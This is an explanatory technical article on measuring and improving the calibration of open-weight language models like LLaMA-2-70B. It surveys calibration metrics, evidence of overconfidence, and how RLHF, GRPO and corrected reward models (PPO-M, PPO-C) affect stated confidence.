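# Modifying open-weight language models such as LLaMA-2-70B to improve their uncertainty estimation

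## What calibration means, and how LLaMA-2-70B was found overconfident

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, read and change. A well-known example is LLaMA-2-70B, which has about 70 billion parameters and was released by Meta in July 2023. Like most language models, it tends to be overconfident, meaning that its confidence in its answers is higher, on average, than the share of them that are right. This matters when people use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check, because they are less likely to check a wrong answer marked 99% than one marked 60%. Users of a commercial model can do little about this beyond rewording their questions, but users of an open-weight model can change the model itself. Since 2023, researchers have tried doing so at almost every point where it is possible. They have rescaled the output probabilities, fine-tuned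 models on their own graded answers, replaced single weight values with probability distributions, rewarded accurate confidence during reinforcement learning, and edited the activations inside a model while it runs.

In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) asked LLaMA-2-70B, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for answers and a percentage expressing confidence in each. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, LLaMA-2-70B averaged 94.7% confidence and got 43% right. It was underconfident when classifying the sentiment of 100 sentences as positive or negative, with 80.6% confidence and 91% right. The researchers excluded LLaMA-2-70B and PaLM 2 from a third task, tagging the names of people, places and organizations, because neither could do it without repeated instructions.

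On the math problems, GPT-3.5 averaged 99.8% confidence and solved 25%, while PaLM 2 averaged 99.6% and solved 56%. GPT-4 also averaged 99.8%, but it solved 93%, so its confidence looked about right. All four models, including LLaMA-2-70B, gave nearly the same confidence for every answer, and only GPT-4 was accurate enough to justify it. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro question whether GPT-4 was really better calibrated or just more accurate.

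These experiments were small. Each model answered each set of 100 items once, in December 2023. Sampling error alone means that LLaMA-2-70B's true math accuracy could be from about 33% to 53%, so it was clearly overconfident on these problems, but the exact size of the gap is quite uncertain. The math prompt is a bigger concern. It told the models to output only the answer and the percentage, without intermediate steps, and language models do much of their arithmetic in the steps they write down. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that GPT-3.5 solved 28% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 80.3% when it reasoned step by step. LLaMA-2-70B would probably have improved too, so some of its 52-point gap comes from an instruction that lowered its accuracy without changing its stated confidence.

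Groot and Valdenegro-Toro end their paper by noting that LLaMA-2-70B is open, so future researchers could investigate whether modifying it directly would improve its uncertainty estimates. They did not try any modifications.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers to which it gives 70%, 70% are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

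$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can check this at every value of *p*. The usual workaround is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

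$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins, and |*B*ₘ| the number of answers in bin *m*. Zero is perfect. (The formula printed in *Overconfidence is Key* divides by the number of bins where it should divide by the number of answers. With 100 answers and ten bins that would make every result ten times too large, and the values in the paper fit the standard definition.)

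On the math task, nearly all of LLaMA-2-70B's confidences fell in the bin from 90% to 100%. If all of them had, the ECE sum would have a single term, the gap between average confidence (94.7%) and average accuracy (43%). That gap is 51.7 percentage points, the ECE that Groot and Valdenegro-Toro report. On the sentiment task, the ECE was 13.4 points although average confidence and average accuracy differed by only 10.4, because a few bins erred in the opposite direction from the rest. ECE takes absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Researchers therefore usually report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus average accuracy.

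ECE has two weaknesses. It depends on where the bin edges fall, because errors in opposite directions cancel when they land in the same bin. More seriously, ECE can be perfect even when a model's confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a model solves 43% of the problems and reports 43% confidence in every answer, all its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point in a footnote about a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence.

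Empty calibration of this kind also appears in real results. When Xiong and colleagues let GPT-4 reason step by step on GSM8K, it reached 93.6% accuracy and assigned 100% confidence to every answer. Its ECE was 0.064, which looks close to ideal even though its confidence did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Two further measures catch the problem. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

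$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

If a model assigns the same confidence to every answer, all comparisons are ties and its AUROC is 0.5, no better than random. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. It therefore cannot detect overconfidence, just as ECE cannot detect a lack of discrimination.

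The Brier score responds to both faults. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. If a model is right 43% of the time and always assigns 43% confidence, its score is 0.43 × 0.57² + 0.57 × 0.43², or 0.245. If the same model always assigns 94.7%, its score is about 0.51. Another, hypothetical model also solves 43 problems in 100, but it assigns 76% to half of its answers, of which 38 are right, and 10% to the other half, of which 5 are right.

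| Confidence attached to the answers (accuracy 43%) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.7% every time | 0.517 | 0.50 | 0.512 |
| 43% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.245 |
| 76% on one half, 10% on the other | 0 | 0.84 | 0.136 |

An intervention that moved LLaMA-2-70B from the first row to the second would remove all of its calibration error, but only a move towards the third row would let users tell its good answers from its bad ones.

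The second row implies a simple benchmark. A model with accuracy *a* that always reports *a* as its confidence has a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), and confidence unrelated to correctness can't be expected to do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the version for four-option questions answered at random with 25% confidence, which is 0.1875. Five of the 15 commercial models it tested scored worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 82.7% accuracy, scored 0.103. Always reporting 82.7% would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence carried information about individual questions.

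The squaring in the Brier score is there for a reason. Suppose an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model reports *p*. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If the score instead used the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, the expected score would be a straight line in *p*, and the best report would almost always be 0% or 100%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would score best at a stated confidence of 100%, so training on this score would train the model to be overconfident. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is also proper, and it is the loss that language models are first trained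 on.

### Three places to read a confidence

All of these measures require a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and there are three common ways to get one from a language model.

The first is token probability. At each step the model computes a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, one can read off the probability of the letter "B". For a longer answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, usually with a correction for length. The result measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that chocolate milk comes from brown cows, where each word follows naturally from the last. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into another difficulty, caused by step-by-step reasoning, in a comparison they had planned for *Confidence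 Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once the reasoning has named option C, the probability of then writing "C" reflects consistency with the earlier text more than uncertainty about the question.

Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how confident it is. Eliciting it requires no access to the model's internals, and it can in principle refer to the whole claim. But the numbers tend to be multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and Xiong and colleagues think this pattern may imitate how people write about their own certainty.

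The remaining method samples several answers to the same question and counts how many agree. With *M* samples, the confidence in an answer is the fraction that match it:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\text{sample } i \text{ gives the same answer}\}$$

This takes *M* times as much compute, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. It works very well on arithmetic, presumably because wrong calculations produce many different answers. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.548 for the model's stated confidence and 0.927 for agreement among five samples. The gain was much smaller on professional law questions, from 0.522 to 0.656.

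Modifying a model can improve one of these signals without changing the others. Temperature scaling, for instance, rescales token probabilities but does not change the percentage that the model writes in its answer.

### What prompting achieved

Before anybody modified LLaMA 2 to improve its uncertainty estimates, Tian and colleagues tested how much rewording the question could help. They compared several wordings on five chat models, including Llama-2-70B-Chat, the version Meta had trained further to follow instructions and please users. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions.

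Their baseline sampled ten answers and used the frequency of the most common one as the confidence. They meant this to estimate the model's own probabilities, which many commercial systems did not disclose, though it measures agreement among samples. They compared it with several forms of verbalized confidence. One prompt asked for a guess and a probability. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, on the theory that considering alternatives makes people less certain and might do the same for models. A third asked for a phrase such as "likely", which they converted into the accuracy of answers given with that phrase on separate calibration questions.

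| Llama-2-70B-Chat, from Tian and colleagues | TriviaQA ECE | SciQ ECE | TruthfulQA ECE | TriviaQA AUC | SciQ AUC | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency among ten samples | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.707 | 0.407 |
| One guess, stated probability | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.386 | 0.793 | 0.648 | 0.502 |
| Four guesses, stated probabilities | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.231 | 0.816 | 0.648 | 0.465 |
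| Phrase, translated with calibration questions | 0.077 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.779 | 0.590 | 0.435 |

The AUC in this table is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers. This differs from AUROC. A higher AUC is better, but it rises with overall accuracy as well as with how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

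Asking for a probability roughly halved the calibration error on trivia, and asking for four guesses reduced it more on the other two sets. On trivia and science, though, the AUC also fell. Some of that fall may be due to accuracy, since the most common of ten answers is more likely to be right than a single one. The bottom row deserves the most suspicion because on SciQ it has the best ECE in the table (0.019) but the worst AUC of any method on that set (0.590). Much like the second row of the earlier example, the phrases were right on average but of little use for sorting answers. Tian and colleagues conclude that verbalized confidence helped Llama-2-70B-Chat much less consistently than it helped the GPT and Claude models. They also found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that rewards answers people prefer, had generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's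 token probabilities.

Xiong and colleagues got far worse results from LLaMA 2 at the same size. They used a plain prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence level, and tested it on eight question sets covering arithmetic, common sense, symbolic puzzles, law and ethics. ECE averaged 0.436 and AUROC 0.564. On GSM8K the ECE reached 0.718, higher than Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's figure for the same dataset. On sports questions the AUROC was 0.485, slightly worse than chance. With the same prompt, GPT-4 averaged an ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627, so even the best model of the time was poor at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

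Xiong and colleagues also compared more elaborate prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their results show that an improved ECE can be misleading. Step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-3.5's ECE on GSM8K from 0.66 to 0.10 because accuracy rose to near the model's confidence, which barely changed. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

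### The same fault in newer open models

The difficulty of the questions probably explains the gap between the two sets of LLaMA 2 results. Michael and colleagues ran a preregistered study of 11 models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern, called the hard-easy effect, has long been familiar from research on people.

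The LifeEval test was designed to isolate difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. At a margin of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, they averaged 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true probability did. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 72.0% confidence against a true success rate of 53.5%. The five reasoning models in the study, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed almost no overconfidence, averaging 53.5% confidence against a true success rate of 54.2%.

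LLaMA-2-70B's results in *Overconfidence is Key* resemble the hard-easy effect but go further. Its confidence was 14 points higher on the math problems than on the sentiment task, although its accuracy was 48 points lower. If its confidence had only responded too weakly to difficulty, it would not have been higher on the math problems. The size of a model's overconfidence therefore depends on the questions used to measure it. An intervention that lowers every confidence score by ten points will appear to help on a hard test but will make calibration worse on an easy one.

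The evidence is starker for smaller open models. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to answer 524 TriviaQA questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The models came from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, plus a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. All are newer than LLaMA 2, though not the newest available in 2026. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. On average, 91.7% of the readable responses gave a confidence of 95% or more, while accuracy ranged from 59% to 76%. Two of the models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, never gave a confidence below 50% in more than 500 questions.

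AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which is above chance but depends on the few answers rated below the top of the scale. Cacioli therefore considers the problem worse than miscalibration, because if nearly every answer has the same number, rescaling cannot recover differences that are missing from the model's output. Changing the format did not help either. When the prompt asked the models to choose among ten verbal categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven got fewer than 5% of the questions right, apparently because the instruction disrupted their answering.

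The study tested only one numeric prompt and one categorical prompt, on trivia questions, with compressed versions of the models, and it always took the model's most probable output. Richer prompts or larger models might do better. Averaged across the models, confidence was lower on the questions that more of them got wrong, with a correlation of 0.50 between difficulty and confidence. Cacioli takes this to mean that the models hold some information about which questions are hard, but that most of it is lost when they write a confidence number. If so, a modification could help the models express more of that information.

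### Changing a 70-billion-parameter model at an affordable cost

Until 2021 the obvious way to modify a model was full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. This takes several times as much memory as the model itself, because training has to store a gradient and the optimizer's running averages for each weight, often at higher precision than the weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the requirement for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at 1.2 terabytes.

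Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. A layer of the network multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*₀. LoRA adds a second path:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

*A* is a matrix with *r* rows and *B* is one with *r* columns, where *r*, the rank, is a small number such as 8, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*₀ but far fewer free values. LLaMA-2-70B works with vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a square weight matrix has about 67 million entries. At rank 8, *A* and *B* together have 131,072, or 512 times fewer. Training starts with *B* at zero, so the modified model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, one can add *BA* to *W*₀ permanently, which makes the new model no slower than the old one, or store it as a separate adapter. Hu and colleagues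 used LoRA on GPT-3 to cut training memory to 350 gigabytes and the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each and trains LoRA matrices on top of them, so a 65-billion-parameter model can be fine-tuned on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. *FinLoRA* (2024) reports similar memory use for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. At rank 8 and 4 bits, training adjusts 22.28 million parameters, about 0.03% of the model, and needs roughly 43 gigabytes, compared with 151.5 gigabytes just to store the uncompressed model.

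LoRA's small added matrices can change a model enough if the model doesn't have too much to learn. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets the two performed the same, provided that LoRA was applied to all the weight matrices and not just those of the attention layers, where Hu and colleagues had applied it. LoRA fell behind once the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines explains this by counting bits of information. A complete sampled answer graded only as right or wrong yields about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters to store them. The runs described in detail use models of 30 billion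 parameters or fewer, so applying the result to a 70-billion-parameter model is a plausible extrapolation.

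## How reward training makes models overconfident, and correcting the reward model

Most open-weight chat models are less well calibrated than the base models they were built from. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text, and its token probabilities tend to roughly match how often it is right. Further training to please users or pass automatic checks usually weakens that match.

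### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Next-token training minimizes the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, so an overconfident model has a higher training loss than necessary. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. If those questions have two possible answers, the average loss is 0.696, and lowering the confidence to 60% would cut it to 0.673. Training should find such a simple improvement. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn.

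Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a shorter argument for a weaker kind of calibration. They multiply all of a model's probabilities above some threshold by a common factor and show that the slope of the loss with respect to that factor equals the miscalibration at that threshold. The miscalibration is therefore zero at a minimum of the loss.

Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on the task. To become less confident in "Paris", a model must lower the probability of every sentence that gives Paris as the answer, which it can do only if it can predict its own answer before writing the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence, but not when they reason step by step first. They tested this on four datasets with models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including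 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Only base models giving short answers were reliably calibrated. In one family of Mistral-7B models, fine-tuning on example conversations largely preserved calibration, but later training on human preferences broke it.

### Base and chat models compared

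The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D were well calibrated, but they became less so after reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not release the weights, so outside researchers could not investigate the cause further.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison with six pairs of open base and chat models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They also ran each chat model with and without its chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

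| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat, no template | ECE, chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
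| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Chat training raised accuracy and worsened calibration in all six cases. On average it added 13.1 points of expected calibration error (ECE), and the template added another 2.7. Gemma 3 4B got 41.9% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.421, so it must have assigned nearly 100% probability to almost every answer. Within each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model, and it worsened least in Llama 3.1 70B. But when the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to state how likely each of the four options was to be correct, the ECE of its stated percentages was 0.173 as a base model and 0.414 as a chat model.

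Part of the chat models' overconfidence depended on who appeared to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model whether an answer was correct and measured the probability it assigned to "true". This probability averaged 15.8 points higher when the answer was in the model's own message than when it was in the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence without retraining, but it lowered the confidence that Llama 3.1 70B stated as a percentage by only 1.5 points.

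Chat training often makes calibration worse, but not always. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and chat models on classifying users' requests. Five chat models were worse calibrated than their base models and three were better. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.066, down from 0.173 for the base model, though the confidence measure was only approximate. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that the option probabilities of all the LLaMA 2 chat models it tested were anti-calibrated on one dataset. On open-ended questions, however, some other measures of uncertainty improved with chat training.

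Using the base model to supply confidence for the chat model's answers works poorly for models that reason at length, even if the base model is better calibrated. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), confidence taken from the base model did worse than agreement among samples for all five Qwen3 models tested. One likely reason is that long chains of reasoning are unlike the text the base model learned to predict.

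### How a reward sharpens probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that get a high reward *r*. To stop it from drifting too far from the starting model *p*₀, they subtract a penalty. The new model *p* should maximize

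$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

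$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is largest when *p* equals *p*\*. The best model is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this result for language models.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight becomes 0.6 × e², or about 4.43, and the second's stays at 0.40. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 92% and 8%. If the starting model was calibrated and the reward model favors the likelier answer in this way on every question of this kind, that answer will still be right 60% of the time, but the trained model will give it a probability of about 92%.

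This sharpening doesn't require a faulty reward model. The usual training loss for reward models is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_{\text{chosen}})-r(y_{\text{rejected}})\bigr),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, a perfectly fitted reward model gives it an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. For a starting model split 50/50, a β of 1 leads to 60/40, matching the people's preferences, but a β of 0.1 leads to 98/2. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this excess preference collapse, and they think it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not the letter is right. With no penalty at all, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective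 contains no reference to the base model.

In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the formula is better at predicting which way the model's outputs will shift than how far. It applies to everything the model writes, including any confidence number. If "Confidence: 9" gets a higher reward than "Confidence: 5", training makes the model more likely to write 9.

### Rewards for correct answers

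*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula holds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because only the source of the reward is different. In RLVR, an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The check cannot favor a confident tone, but it also doesn't reward admitting ignorance. An answer with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05 and "I don't know" gets 0, so any guess that might be right has a higher average reward than admitting ignorance.

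Kalai and colleagues prove this for any right-or-wrong grading and argue that the benchmarks developers compete on have the same effect. Of the ten popular benchmarks they list, nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. An answer with chance *q* of being right then has an expected score of

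$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

A reward of 1 or 0 also ignores any confidence the model states. A correct answer earns the same reward at 55% confidence as at 99%, so the reward doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. It doesn't necessarily make the model overconfident either. Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models on life expectancy and found hardly any overconfidence.

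The algorithm can add a bias of its own. Most RLVR today uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Each answer *i* gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)+\epsilon},$$

where std is the standard deviation within the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

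Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested GRPO on questions whose outcomes are partly random, such as whether switching off a gene will strongly affect a cell. The model predicts a probability and receives the logarithmic score as its reward. This score is proper, so training on it should produce calibrated predictions. It did with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and RLOO, but not with GRPO. PPO compares each reward with a second network's prediction, and RLOO compares it with the average reward of the other answers in the group. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

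| Training algorithm | ECE, simulated questions | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by std | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

For the simulated questions, a minimal model chose a number from 0.01 to 0.99. After GRPO training, it always chose 0.01 when the true probability was below one half and 0.99 when it was above. The gene experiments used Qwen3-4B.

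Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and GRPO compares two of the model's predictions, 70% and 90%. The 90% prediction scores 0.25 higher than the 70% prediction if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.15 lower, as it should. But GRPO divides the differences within each group by their spread, so the better prediction always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 90% prediction now gets +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, an average of +0.4, so training pushes the model towards 99%. The division has removed the heavy penalty for being confidently wrong that made the score proper.

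Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in calculations with the Brier score. The bias matters most when researchers use GRPO to train the predicted probabilities themselves, and leaving out the division corrects it. Their result doesn't show that ordinary RLVR on mathematics, where rewards are 1 or 0, has this effect.

### Reward models that favor high confidence numbers

The tilting formula does not specify what reward models favor in RLHF. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer higher stated confidence regardless of answer quality. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set that labels one answer in each pair as preferred, and added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10. They then attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to the answers.

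The reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher reward when it came with a high confidence score than with a low one, whether it was a preferred or a rejected answer. When the rejected answer had the high score and the preferred answer the low one, the models chose the rejected answer far more often than they did without scores. A rejected answer is one that people judged to be worse, which often but not always means it is factually wrong. The test covers confidence scores added at the end of an answer, not a confident tone in the text.

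Training on such a reward model worsened calibration, as expected, when the prompts asked for confidence. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence number. On TruthfulQA, ECE was 0.425 after ordinary PPO and 0.548 after the version with confidence requests. On GSM8K, that version's AUROC was 0.5, so its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance.

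The effect of ordinary PPO is less clear. In the paper's results for Llama3-8B, PPO lowered ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons with the model before reinforcement learning, although the paper describes PPO as making calibration worse. Higher accuracy explains some of the improvement. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, which brought it closer to the model's already very high confidence.

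### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, neither of which needs correct answers to questions. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model:

1. Take preference pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and add the instruction to state confidence.
2. Make two copies of each answer, one with a random high number and one with a random low number.
3. Fine-tune an existing reward model to give the preferred answer a higher reward with the high number, and the rejected answer a higher reward with the low number.
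4. Run PPO as usual with the corrected reward model.

With *h* and *l* for the high and low numbers, the loss in step 3 is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\bigr),$$

where *y*ᶜ is the preferred answer and *y*ʳ the rejected one.

The second remedy, PPO-C, keeps the old reward model and changes the calculation during training. It removes the confidence number from the answer, obtains a reward *r̂* for the rest, and compares it with a running average Δ of recent rewards. With the stated confidence *s* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

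$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5).$$

An answer that scores one point above the average gains another point at full confidence and loses one at zero confidence. These adjustments are reversed for an answer one point below the average.

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B's stated confidence when it answered without reasoning first.

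| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Object counting | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.861 | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.505 | 0.431 |
| PPO | 0.884 | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.508 | 0.408 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.895 | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.497 | 0.495 |
| PPO-M | 0.839 | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.479 | 0.385 |
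| PPO-C | 0.803 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.441 | 0.332 |

Both methods beat PPO on every dataset, and PPO-C brought the model close to calibration on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On GSM8K, the model solved only about one in nine problems without step-by-step reasoning and remained extremely overconfident. When it reasoned step by step, PPO-M lowered ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with PPO.

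AUROC hardly changed, averaging 0.545 for PPO, 0.556 for PPO-M and 0.542 for PPO-C over the six datasets in the table. The corrected models stated lower confidence, but their confidence scores were little better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The form of the rewards may be part of the reason. PPO-C's reward is linear in *s*, so the best confidence score for any answer is either 0 or 1. A score based on absolute differences has the same fault. PPO-M's training data pair good answers with high confidence scores and bad answers with low ones, so the reward model never learns when a 6 would be right. Later researchers have used proper scoring rules as the reward instead.

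PPO-M and PPO-C changed general quality only slightly compared with PPO. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 with PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical requests, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7. Mistral-7B showed similarly small differences in both directions.

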